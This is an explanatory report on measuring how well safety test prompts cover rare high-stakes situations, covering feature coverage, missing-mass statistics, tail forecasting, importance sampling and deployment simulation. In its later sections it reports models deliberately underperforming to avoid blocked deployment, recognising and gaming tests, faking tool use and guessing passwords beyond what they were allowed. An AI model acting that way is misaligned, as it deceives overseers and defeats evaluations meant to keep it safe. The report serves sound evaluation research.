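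Deliberately changing coverage tests its effect better than a correlation does. When the researchers wrote examples for 30%, 60% and then all of the missing features, the score rose from 45.6% to 46.6% and then 49.1%. (These scores are lower because the team trained only the classifier's final layer.) Scores also rose with coverage when every set had 200 examples, so more data does not explain the whole gain. Coverage helped by three or four points, less than a correlation of 0.95 might suggest.

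Recognising a toxic request is also different from responding to it well. The team's test of a preference model is somewhat closer to a test of behaviour. With the synthetic data, the model chose the better of two responses 76.2% of the time, up from 62.9%. On safety questions, its accuracy rose from 51.9% to 75.6%.

The team also looked at sycophancy and survival instinct, two of the traits that most worry safety researchers. They found only five missing features for sycophancy and seven for survival instinct, and kept just three synthetic examples. They measured how far they could push the model's answers in either direction by altering its activations. The result improved, but it does not show how the model would behave without those alterations.

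### Nearly full coverage of safety features

*Qwen-Scope* applied a similar method to training an assistant. A judge model read descriptions of about 65,000 features in Qwen3-8B and selected those that seemed useful for safety training. For each selected feature, a language model wrote a direct request and some disguised versions of it. It then wrote refusals to harmful requests and helpful answers to the others. The system kept only the prompts that activated the selected feature.

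These prompts activated 99.74% of the target features, far more than the same number of undirected safety prompts or examples from an existing dataset. Much of this figure is due to the filter, which discards every prompt that misses its target, so coverage will be high as long as the generator succeeds once for each feature.

The researchers therefore fine-tuned the model and tested its responses. Every version in the table also had the same general training data.

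| Safety examples | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 real | 22.0% | 34.5% | 71.75% |
| 4,000 real and 4,000 undirected synthetic | 20.0% | 36.0% | 72.00% |
| 4,000 real and 4,000 feature-directed synthetic | 24.0% | 20.5% | 77.75% |
| 120,000 real | 21.0% | 21.5% | 78.75% |

A model trained on 8,000 feature-directed examples was nearly as accurate as one trained on 120,000 real examples. Its whole improvement over the model trained on undirected prompts came from refusing fewer harmless requests. It answered slightly more of the harmful ones, 24% compared with 20%. All the rates are multiples of half a percentage point, which suggests about 200 test prompts of each kind. With that few, the rise in harmful requests answered may be chance, but the fall in refusals is too large to be explained that way.

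Fewer needless refusals make an assistant more useful, but a team preparing for rare disasters cares more about preventing answers to harmful requests. Suppose that answering a harmful request is L times as bad as refusing a harmless one. For 100 requests of each kind, the weighted errors total 20L + 36 with the undirected set and 24L + 20.5 with the feature-directed set. If the measured rates are right, the feature-directed set is better only when L is below about 3.9. Harmless requests are far more common in real use, which raises that limit, but L could be in the thousands or more for the most serious situations. *Qwen-Scope* cautions that feature coverage does not guarantee better behaviour.

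### What the dictionary leaves out

Each method can find gaps only among the concepts it starts with. *RACC* demonstrates this by calibrating its method on two of ten categories of harm, then testing it on sets of 100 prompts. Coverage was 25.10% lower for prompts from two other categories than for prompts from the two used for calibration. The paper presents this as proof that the method measures the concepts it was given. But for a team looking for neglected dangers, prompts about a new kind of harm can score worse than prompts about familiar ones.

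The calibration set also consists of harmful requests, while many rare high-stakes situations involve none. The power-grid operator asks a legitimate question, and the agent facing a login screen is doing an ordinary task. RACC might give a prompt about either situation as little credit as it gives other harmless text.

A dictionary of 65,000 features is broader, but both systems narrow it before they look for gaps. Li and colleagues count a feature as missing only if it appears in the reference data, so they can't detect a situation absent from both datasets. *Qwen-Scope* avoids that restriction but relies on a judge to decide which features matter for safety. Such a judge would probably consider a feature for login pages irrelevant, even though login pages led Anthropic's models to guess passwords.

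Counting features one at a time can miss dangerous combinations, as it can with scenario factors. Counting pairs of features would help, but 65,536 features form more than two billion pairs. Even the 214 missing features in the toxicity experiment form 22,791 pairs.

Features from a single layer may also miss behaviour that develops over many steps. When Li and colleagues tried their method on mathematics and programming, it gained at most about 1.5 percentage points. They suggest that such tasks depend on several layers working together. The same could be true when an agent makes a series of reasonable decisions that lead to a dangerous outcome.

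Measured coverage also depends on the activation threshold, so a coverage figure means very little without it. In the toxicity experiment, the synthetic data activated 82% of the missing features at the lowest threshold but only 41% at a stricter one. For one set of prompts and one model, RACC's single-concept coverage was 72%, 52% or 20%, depending on the threshold. In its Qwen model, the original prompts already covered 100% of concept pairs, to the nearest percentage point.

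### Active features and good responses

A feature can be active in both good and bad behaviour. *Qwen-Scope* found features behind a fault in which a model repeats itself endlessly, and showed that strengthening them could cause the repetition and weakening them could reduce it. But the same features were also active when a user had asked the model to repeat a question, so their activity showed that the model was repeating something but not whether the repetition was appropriate.

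The same ambiguity affects prompts. In one test of *RACC*, the prompt that added most to pairwise coverage was "Can you explain your approach to protecting user data from hackers?" It activated 24 concepts and covered 276 pairs, although a model could answer it without risk. A tester who selected prompts by this score alone would choose it ahead of requests that could cause harm.

Coverage has a further weakness as a measure of training data, because *Qwen-Scope* calculates it only from the prompts. If someone replaced every refusal in the data with a harmful answer, coverage would still be 99.74%.

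*Qwen-Scope* also used the repetition features in training. Ordinary reinforcement learning seldom produces endless repetition, so there are few chances to penalise it. *Qwen-Scope* strengthened the features in one response from each group to cause repetition, which the normal scoring then discouraged. Repetition fell faster and further than with ordinary training in all three models tested. This method gives a developer examples of a rare fault without having to find the prompts that cause it. Applying it to something like deception would be harder, because the developer would need features that reliably produce deception and a grader that reliably recognises it.

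### Coverage after training

Training changes the internal states that a prompt produces in a model. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on one round of synthetic data, then searched again and found 113 missing features. New examples activated about 64% of them, and the score rose from 61.1% to 64.2%. A prompt set that fills every gap before training may therefore have gaps afterwards.

Safety training may also hide some of the features a developer needs to count. Of the three models Li and colleagues compared, Qwen2 had the fewest features for explicitly toxic content, and Mistral had the most. They think Qwen2's stronger safety training suppresses such features. If they are right, a model with stronger safety training could appear to have fewer gaps because its dictionary has fewer features for dangerous subjects.

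Another model's feature dictionary can help a developer find gaps that the model's own features miss. Qwen2 scored between 1.6 and 5.1 points higher when trained on examples written for features missing from Llama's internal states than when trained on examples based on its own features. Llama was the weaker of the two at recognising toxic requests before this training, so the developer doesn't need a more capable model to find these gaps.

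## Estimating what a set of prompts has missed

Scenario factors and internal features both measure coverage against a list, so they miss any situation that the list leaves out. Statisticians can sometimes estimate from a sample alone how much of the population it has missed, and ecologists and software testers rely on such estimates. The same methods work for prompts, but the results apply only to the population that the prompts were sampled from.

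### Rare events and clean results

If a generator has probability p of writing a certain situation in each prompt, the chance that the situation appears at least once in n independent prompts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A set of 10,000 prompts has a 63% chance of including a situation with a probability of one in 10,000, and a set of 30,000 has a 95% chance. If the situation has a probability of one in ten million, 10,000 prompts have a 0.1% chance of including it, and a 95% chance requires 30 million prompts.

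The same formula shows how much a tester can infer from a run without failures. If a model has a failure rate of p, it will pass n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. A tester who sees no failures can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the limit is 0.03%, which would still allow 300 failures a day in a service with a million uses a day. Lowering the limit to one in a million takes three million tests without a failure.

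Anthropic's main behavioural audit ran about 4,100 sessions. If they had been independent, a behaviour that never appeared in them could still occur in up to one in 1,400 sessions of the same kind. The audit concentrates on difficult situations, so its sessions differ from real use. Zhao (2026) argues in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* that a failure rate describes a model together with a pattern of use, which engineers call an operational profile. Two people using identical software can see very different numbers of failures.

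Prompts are often not independent either. If a set of 10,000 prompts contains 50 rewordings of each of 200 scenarios, and the model responds the same way to every rewording of a scenario, the set amounts to only 200 tests. The upper limit on the failure rate is then 1.5% instead of 0.03%. If the judge also overlooks half of all failures, the limit doubles.

Zhao also cites a study by Adams of nine large IBM software products. About a third of the faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2. This calculation weights all failures equally, which is reasonable for reliability, but a safety team would still want to find a fault that occurs once in 5,000 years if it could open a dam.

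### Counting the kinds seen once

The missing mass of a sample is the total probability, under the process that produced it, of all the outcomes the sample doesn't contain. I. J. Good and Alan Turing found a way to estimate it while breaking German ciphers during the Second World War. Ecologists had a similar problem with animals. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) describes how Fisher, Corbet and Williams used the numbers of rarely seen species to learn about unseen ones.

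Let kind i have probability pᵢ of appearing in each prompt. It is absent from n prompts with probability (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ, so the expected missing mass is

Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ

The kind appears exactly once with probability npᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹, because any one of the n prompts could contain it and all the others must miss it. If f₁ is the number of kinds that appear exactly once, then

expected f₁ ÷ n = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹

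The right-hand side is the expected missing mass after n − 1 prompts, which is almost the same as after n. This gives the Good-Turing estimate:

missing mass ≈ f₁ ÷ n

The share of prompts whose kind appears only once in the set estimates how often the next prompt will be of a new kind. This works because a prompt set aside at random is of a kind missing from the rest only if that kind appears once in the whole set.

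Suppose a team generates 10,000 prompts, sorts them into kinds and finds 300 kinds that appear only once. The Good-Turing estimate of the missing mass is 300 ÷ 10,000 = 3%. If the generator wrote another 1,000 prompts, about 30 would belong to kinds absent from the first 10,000. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) presents estimators that can have lower bias and error than Good-Turing.

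The team needs a consistent way to tell the kinds apart, but it doesn't need to know them in advance. If every different wording counts as a kind, almost every prompt is unique and the missing mass is close to 100%. If the only kinds are "safe" and "dangerous", it is zero. Labels that a model invents as it goes can make the figure meaningless. In the packaging experiment by Lingo and Chhajer, GPT-5-mini produced 707 category labels for 950 ideas. If each idea had one label, at least 464 labels appeared only once, which would put the missing mass at about 49% or more. Much of that would come from the model giving similar ideas different names.

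### From rainforests to fuzzers

A fuzzer tests software by feeding it huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. It may run for days without finding a fault, and its operator then has to decide whether to stop. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) treats this as a problem in ecology. Each input is like an animal caught in a survey, and its species is the path it takes through the program and whether the program crashes.

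Böhme ran the popular fuzzer AFL on a library that reads JPEG images. After 12 hours, AFL had tried 63.6 million inputs, and 447 paths had appeared exactly once. The chance that the next input would take a new path was therefore about 447 ÷ 63.6 million, or seven in a million. After 24 hours, with 124.8 million inputs and 95 such paths, the chance had fallen to about eight in ten million. A crash would also count as a new species, so the chance that the next input causes the first crash is at most this figure.

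If AFL's inputs were independent, the rule of three would put the chance of a crash even lower, at about 2.4 in 100 million. The Good-Turing figure is still useful because it measures how much of the program's behaviour the fuzzer has yet to reach. A team generating prompts may also want to know which situations are missing before it has a model to test.

The estimate can be taken further by counting the kinds that appeared twice, f₂. The formula that Böhme used is approximately

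number of unseen kinds ≈ f₁² ÷ (2f₂)

After 12 hours AFL had found 4,944 paths, of which 70 had appeared twice. The formula gives about 1,430 unseen paths, so AFL had found roughly 78% of those it could reach. By 24 hours the figure was 98%, and six more days raised it by only about two percentage points.

In the prompt example, 300 kinds appeared once. If 150 appeared twice, the formula gives 300 unseen kinds with an average probability of one in 10,000 each, and writing several times as many prompts would reveal most of them. If only three appeared twice, it gives 15,000 unseen kinds with an average probability of one in 500,000 each. The missing mass is 3% in both cases, but in the second case the team would need millions of prompts to see most of the unseen kinds.

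These formulas assume that the sampling process stays the same, but AFL changes what it tries based on what it has found. Böhme found that the estimates still worked reasonably well. However, *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) reports that standard estimators can substantially underestimate the risk for fuzzers that adapt. A prompt generator that keeps a memory or targets missing features adapts in a similar way.

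Removing near-duplicates distorts the estimate in the opposite direction. After thorough deduplication, almost every kind of prompt appears only once, so the missing mass looks close to 100% even if the generator would produce nothing new. The team should make the estimate from the unfiltered output.

Good-Turing can also give a wrong estimate when one input belongs to several kinds at once, as a prompt does if the kinds are pairs of factor values or internal features. In *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, Lee and Böhme (2025) give the example of a hypothetical program whose hundredth test enters a long, unexplored branch. The number of code elements seen in only one test jumps from 4 to 1,021, so Good-Turing gives 1,021 ÷ 100 = 10.21, which cannot be a probability. They instead count the tests that contain at least one such element. There are three, so the estimate is 3%. On eight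 real programs, this method's median error was a fifth of Good-Turing's. An alignment team that counts features or pairs should likewise count the prompts that contain a feature or pair found in no other prompt, since one unusual prompt may contain dozens of unique pairs.

### What the generator never writes

In a footnote, Böhme limits every statistical claim in *STADS* to inputs that the fuzzer AFL can generate. A fuzzer can't find a fault in code it can't reach, however long it runs, so *Reachable Coverage* (Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) treats the reachable part of a program as a measure of the fuzzer itself.

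This restriction is severe for synthetic prompts. Suppose a generator writes only 50 stock scenarios, each equally often. In 10,000 prompts, each scenario appears about 200 times and none appears exactly once, so the estimated missing mass is zero. The estimate is correct, because the generator has nothing else to write. But a reader who took zero to mean complete coverage would be wrong if none of the 50 scenarios involved a failing dam. A second generator with a much wider range might have a missing mass of 3% and look worse.

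Mode collapse therefore improves the score, so a low missing mass may only mean that the generator is narrow. A high missing mass is easier to interpret if the labels are consistent, because it means that the generator can still produce kinds of prompts that the set lacks.

A team can get a more useful figure by taking prompts from a different source and sorting them into the same kinds. If 80 of 1,000 prompts written by domain experts belong to kinds that the synthetic set lacks, the synthetic set is missing about 8% of what those experts write. This measures the gap directly, but only for the experts' prompts.

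Missing mass also ignores harm, so even a tiny figure can include the situations that account for most of the expected harm.

### Forecasting the worst prompt

A set of prompts can include the right kind of situation and still fail to reveal a bad response, because the response is rare. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a study led by Anthropic researchers, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict such responses from a small number of prompts. They used the elicitation probability, which is the chance that a given prompt produces a certain behaviour when the model is sampled. A single response shows only whether the behaviour occurred that time, but the elicitation probability can show that one prompt is much more likely to produce the behaviour than another, even if neither has done so yet.

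Checking only a model's most likely response can miss most of the harmful requests it will sometimes comply with. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small model. It complied with 1.6% of them when it gave only its most likely response, but 74% of them led to at least one harmful answer when the researchers sampled 10,000 responses to each.

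The method of Jones and colleagues works as follows:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each prompt in the test set.
2. Convert it to a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, find the share of prompts that score at least as high.
4. Fit a straight line between the score and the logarithm of that share.
5. Extend the line to smaller shares. The score at a share of 1/n is the forecast for the worst of n prompts.

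The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, the upper tail takes one of a few standard shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel shape, which makes the line straight, so each tenfold increase in the number of prompts divides −log p by the same factor. In the table's invented example, that factor is 1.5.

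| Number of prompts | −log p of the worst prompt | Elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.91 | 0.1% | Measured |
| 1,000 | 4.61 | 1% | Measured |
| 10,000 | 3.07 | 4.6% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 2.05 | 12.9% | Forecast |

To test the method, the researchers chose ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological topics. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries for each, all designed to obtain harmful information. In most experiments, they measured the probability that a model would give one particular harmful answer, because they could calculate this without sampling thousands of responses. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 queries and checked them against sets of 10,000 to 90,000.

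When the method used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of its forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings, 72% were. The method underestimated the risk, which is the dangerous kind of error, in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler baseline that fitted a log-normal distribution to all the queries.

The misses could be very large, however. The average error over all settings was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, the rest must have been off by a factor of thousands on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so the absolute differences were small, but a developer with a billion users can't ignore tiny probabilities. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a line fitted to ten points is sensitive to which queries are in the test set.

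The researchers also forecast misaligned actions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 100,000 system prompts by combining 21 domains, 15 tones and several levels of detail. The researchers then asked the model multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. The average error in the forecast probability was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. The prompts in this experiment were closer to ordinary use, but choosing a multiple-choice answer is very different from actually resisting shutdown.

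### When test and deployment prompts differ

In all of these experiments, the same generator wrote both the test queries and the "deployment" queries. Jones and colleagues state this assumption but did not study what happens when it fails. A forecast from synthetic prompts therefore predicts what would happen if the generator wrote many more of them, but real users may write different prompts.

Suppose the forecasts in the table come from a generator that never writes about login screens. Suppose also that in real use, one query in 10,000 leads to a login screen for which the model has no password, and the model guesses the password half the time. Among 100,000 real queries, there would be about ten such cases and five guesses. The worst elicitation probability would be 50%, compared with the forecast of 12.9%. Testing a million more prompts from the same generator would make the line more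 precise, but the forecast would still leave out login screens.

Sampling from real use would remove the mismatch, but a small sample could still miss the problem. A thousand real queries would have a 90% chance of containing no login screen. The ten highest scores would then come from other situations, and nothing in them would suggest a separate group of much worse cases. The method predicts best when the worst prompts are more extreme versions of the bad ones already in the sample.

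Even a difference in style may matter. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3 reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the models that would answer them. For one request about making somebody feel inferior because of their gender, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 was five in a trillion, but it was 1.5 in 1,000 for the worst rewording. Synthetic prompts that describe the right situation in a language model's usual style could therefore give a very poor estimate of the risk when people describe it in their own words.

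Jones and colleagues suggest building test sets from past queries or small trials with users. They add that attackers may change their queries in response to the model, and that people may start using a more capable model in new settings.

### Drawing rare cases on purpose

Importance sampling makes it possible to test rare cases far more often than they occur and still estimate the overall failure rate. As before, let p(s) be the share of real use that falls in kind s, and q(s) the probability that the model misbehaves there. Let g(s) be the share of the tests devoted to that kind. The overall failure rate is Σ p(s)q(s), and the estimate from n tests is

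(1 ÷ n) × Σ p(s) ÷ g(s), summed over the tests that fail

A kind that is overrepresented in the tests gets a small weight, which cancels the excess. Suppose a rare kind makes up one in 10,000 real uses, and the model misbehaves in 20% of those cases and never elsewhere. The true failure rate is 0.002%, and 1,000 ordinary tests would have a 2% chance of showing a failure. If the team devotes half of its 1,000 tests to the rare kind, it should see about 100 failures. Each has a weight of 0.0001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimated failure rate is 100 × 0.0002 ÷ 1,000, which is 0.002%.

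The calculation needs both p(s) and g(s). If the rare kind really makes up one in 1,000 uses, the true failure rate is ten times the estimate. The method can correct for a generator that writes too many or too few prompts about a situation, but if the generator never writes any, g(s) is zero and there are no failures to reweight.

Several studies from 2026 satisfy these conditions by studying cases where the probabilities are known. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) filled templates for school mathematics problems with random names and numbers, so they knew the probability of every prompt. Measuring a failure rate of one in 100,000 to within about 10% would normally take ten million tests. But failures were concentrated on a few values. On one template, 82% of a small OpenAI model's failures involved the fraction 2/7. The researchers repeatedly shifted their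 sampling towards the values that had caused failures, then reweighted the results. In the best case, this took 156 times fewer model responses than uniform sampling.

Their method has to find some failures before it can adjust where it samples. If a round of tests produces none, the sampling stays the same. The researchers also left out combinations of model and template with too few failures to measure. The method therefore could not guide a team's search for a disaster that has never occurred in testing.

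Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to responses instead of prompts. They altered a model's internal activations to make harmful answers more likely, then weighted each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. This matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses. The method requires access to the model's weights, which a developer has but an outside auditor may not. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample from the original model instead and devote more of the sampling to partial responses that seem to be heading towards the rare event. Both methods can measure the risk from a given prompt with much less sampling, but someone still has to supply the prompt.

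Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, created a distribution of prompts whose probabilities they could control. Their system turns random numbers into pieces of text. It then keeps the prompts with the most severe results, explores variations of them, and repeats this with a higher threshold. If three rounds each keep the worst 10%, and 40% of the final group reach the target, the estimated probability is 0.1³ × 0.4, or four in 10,000. With as few as 200 tests, they estimated how often models produced extremely long or repetitive answers. They warn that these figures are for comparing models and do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

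Red teaming, in which people or programs search for prompts that cause failures, usually doesn't provide an estimate of how likely those failures are. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes finding a failure from estimating its probability.

A team that lets a program choose the scenario factors knows g(s) exactly, as long as the finished prompts keep the chosen values. It can also measure the failure rate within each kind without knowing p(s). In the worked example, 100 failures in 500 tests would be alarming whatever the share of real use. To estimate the overall rate, the team can try several values of p(s) without running more tests. A share of one in 10,000 gives a failure rate of 0.002%, and a share of one in a million gives 0.00002%. To choose between them, the team needs evidence about how people use the model.

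## Checking synthetic prompts against real use and real failures

The best evidence of how people use a model is in the developer's own logs. They contain requests that nobody would think to list, in users' own words, so they provide a check on synthetic prompts that doesn't depend on what a generator can produce. To see how a new model behaves, a developer can give it conversations from an older model's logs. OpenAI now does this before releasing a model and calls the method deployment simulation.

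### Replaying conversations with a new model

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, set out five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before.
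4. Add any new kinds to the list of known ones, fix the instructions for an automated grader, and count how often each kind appears. These rates are the forecast.
5. After release, run the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compare the results.

The team replays conversations, so nobody has to write a prompt or guess which situations matter. Coverage depends on how many conversations the team replays and whether its audit recognises misbehaviour. The last step also lets the developer find out if its test was wrong.

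The team analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four releases from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 categories. Eleven concerned harmful content or sensitive conversations, such as hate and self-harm. The other nine included inventing facts, lying about what a tool returned and claiming to have finished work that the model had not done.

The sample leaves out a good deal of real use. It includes only people who let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models. It excludes business accounts, conversations with attached files, the coding agent Codex and all use through OpenAI's API. If a power company built its own assistant on the API, none of that assistant's conversations would be in the sample.

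### How accurate the forecasts were

The simplest forecast is whether a kind of misbehaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared their method, deployment simulation, with Challenging Prompts, a group of test sets whose results OpenAI publishes with its models. In 13 cases, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment simulation got the direction right in 12 of them (92%) and Challenging Prompts in seven (54%).

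Three of the five cases that only the simulation got right were in the extremism category. The hard prompts about extremism had produced no unsafe replies from any of the models, so their score stayed at zero and couldn't predict the changes in the real rate, which rose, fell and rose again.

This experiment compares a random sample of real prompts with Challenging Prompts, a set of real user messages that OpenAI selected because earlier models had responded badly to them. It doesn't test synthetic prompts. Williams and colleagues treat Challenging Prompts as a strong stand-in for traditional tests. Synthetic prompts may well predict real rates worse than this set does, but they didn't measure that.

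Forecasting the rates themselves is harder. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7. For GPT-5.4, assuming that the rates wouldn't change from the previous model would have worked about as well. The simulation was closer than this assumption in 11 of 20 categories and no better on average. It was closer in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but a developer doesn't know which categories those are until after the release.

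The team finalized its GPT-5.4 forecasts after the model's release but before looking at the real results. It later corrected two errors in the comparison, and both corrections made the simulation look less impressive.

The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as though it had searched for something. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. The previous model's rate, 11.0, would have been a better forecast.

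To find the cause of such errors, the team replayed conversations from GPT-5.4's real use, with GPT-5.4 responding again. Because the model and the conversations were the same, any remaining difference from real use had to come from the simulated environment. The environment caused most of the large errors, and without its effect the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Even real prompts can therefore mislead if the software around them behaves differently than it does in real use. Synthetic scenarios are more exposed to this problem because a model often invents the tool results as well as the request.

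Calculator hacking is also the best evidence that the method can find something new. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and an audit of simulated conversations would have revealed it before release. However, the team ran this test after release, on a fairly common behaviour. For GPT-5.4, an audit of about 700,000 real conversations found no new kind of misalignment. This rules out only kinds that occur more often than about once in 35,000 replies, assuming the audit detects anything that appears at least ten times.

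### Agents and their tools

Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots, since one task may involve hundreds of tool calls that read or change files elsewhere. A developer can't safely connect an untested model to the live systems, because the model might cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had a second model make up the tools' responses.

The team tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. A detector model was given a real continuation and a simulated one and asked to pick the real one. At first it wrongly picked the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. The team then gave the tool simulator the original session, a copy of the code from the time of the session, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. With these additions, the detector picked the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the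 50% expected from guessing.

The team had repeatedly adjusted the simulator to beat this detector, so another model might still detect the difference. Even so, the experiment suggests that synthetic text is useful when the request and files are real and the generator only has to fill in what the tools would have returned.

### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside auditors can't see OpenAI's logs. The nearest public equivalent is WildChat, a collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its users got free access to ChatGPT and agreed to let their chats be published. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replayed about 100,000 of these conversations with recent OpenAI models in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*

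Forecasts from WildChat were worse than those from private logs but still useful. Williams and colleagues put their average error at a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts also identified which of two models would do better in a category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking on WildChat prompts at close to the real rate, although nobody had seen that behaviour when the conversations took place.

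WildChat did worst in six categories that Sheahan and Carroll associate with agent work, such as lying about tools, where the errors were about 37 times as large as in the rest. They also report an average error of only 3.6 times across the misalignment categories, most of which are among those six, so a few extreme misses presumably account for much of the 37. WildChat did poorly on agent work because two-thirds of the conversations they used contain no more than two messages from the user, and 3% contain only a greeting.

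Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies reply to 10,000 WildChat prompts and used GPT-5.4 to flag replies as misaligned. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for auditing models with synthetic, high-stakes conversations meant to bring out deception, resistance to oversight and other grave failures. The two methods ranked the models in the same order in 53 of 55 pairs, even though the WildChat prompts came from ordinary chats that were years old.

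Perhaps a model that behaves well in everyday chat tends to behave well when the stakes are high. Sheahan and Carroll also suggest that ordinary faults, such as poor handling of uncertainty, may largely determine Petri's total score. They don't know which explanation is right. If it is the second, a developer could run thousands of high-stakes scenarios and get a score that mostly measures everyday quality. Separate results for each kind of scenario would be more informative than the total. The comparison is also weakened because Sheahan and Carroll took the Petri scores from a published chart and identified some of the models by their release dates.

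### Prompts that a model recognises as tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability or tendency to recognise that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues measured it in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They showed a separate copy of the model a complete conversation and asked whether it came from a test. They also checked the reasoning GPT-5.2 writes before it answers, both for remarks about being in an alignment test and for "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about graders or oversight outside the scenario.

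| Source of the conversations | Classified as a test | Mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-bench (coding) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |

Scheming means that the model secretly pursues its own ends, and reward hacking means that it gets a good score without doing the task as intended. Across all the traditional tests, including three not in the table, the model correctly identified between 98.9% and 100% of conversations as tests. It seems to have relied mostly on format, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer under a certain file name. It recognised even SWE-bench, which consists of real problems from software projects, so real content is not enough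 to hide a test.

The first column shows what the model can work out when asked. The model may not consider the question unprompted, and no SWE-bench run mentioned an alignment test. The other columns capture only recognition that the model writes down.

A model that recognises tests may behave differently in them than in real use. Suppose that, in a certain situation, a model never misbehaves when it takes a prompt for a test, and misbehaves 20% of the time otherwise. If it recognises 99% of the test prompts, the measured failure rate is 0.01 × 20% = 0.2%. If it takes 5% of real cases for tests, the failure rate in use is 0.95 × 20% = 19%. A developer could write a thousand prompts about an unsupervised agent with access to a dam and count that situation as covered, but learn only how the model behaves in tests.

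There is some evidence that recognition changes behaviour. Automated monitors that read GPT-5.2's reasoning judged that thoughts about being tested influenced its decisions far more in alignment tests than in real or simulated use. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya traced such thoughts through the training of an earlier model, o3. The share of alignment tests in which o3 mentioned being tested rose from 2% to 20.6% during part of its reinforcement learning on capabilities, which came before any safety training and included no alignment environments.

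The effect doesn't always make the model look better. In one test, o3 learned that a high score would stop its developers from deploying it. Between the end of that training stage and release, metagaming in this test rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and deliberate underperformance rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. In another test, where the model had an incentive to falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% and misbehaviour from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the model learned to behave well for the right reasons or only stopped writing down its thoughts about the grader.

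They also point out that if a developer turns every failure it catches into a new test and keeps improving the model's score, it may favour models that misbehave only when nobody is likely to notice. Training on scenarios that look like tests may have a similar effect.

The first two rows of the table show that replayed conversations mostly avoid the problem. Better formatting could reduce it in synthetic prompts, but a model may still be less likely to treat a failing dam as real than a homework question, however well the prompt is written.

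### What old conversations cannot contain

Deployment simulation is weakest on the rare situations where aligned behaviour matters most. OpenAI says in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) that the method can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a service that handled 100 million messages a day would have 500 cases a day.

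Replaying more conversations would lower this limit, but it wouldn't help with situations that a new tool or a more capable model will create. Someone who used to ask for advice about a server may now let the model run it. Williams and colleagues warn that their good results across the GPT-5 series provide little evidence about what would happen if models' capabilities changed suddenly.

The method also tests only the next reply, and the old model wrote all the earlier ones. If a new agent's own actions tend to lead to a failure over 20 steps, the replayed conversation may never reach the point where that failure starts. In early experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts, but the categories were mostly faults that can appear in a single reply.

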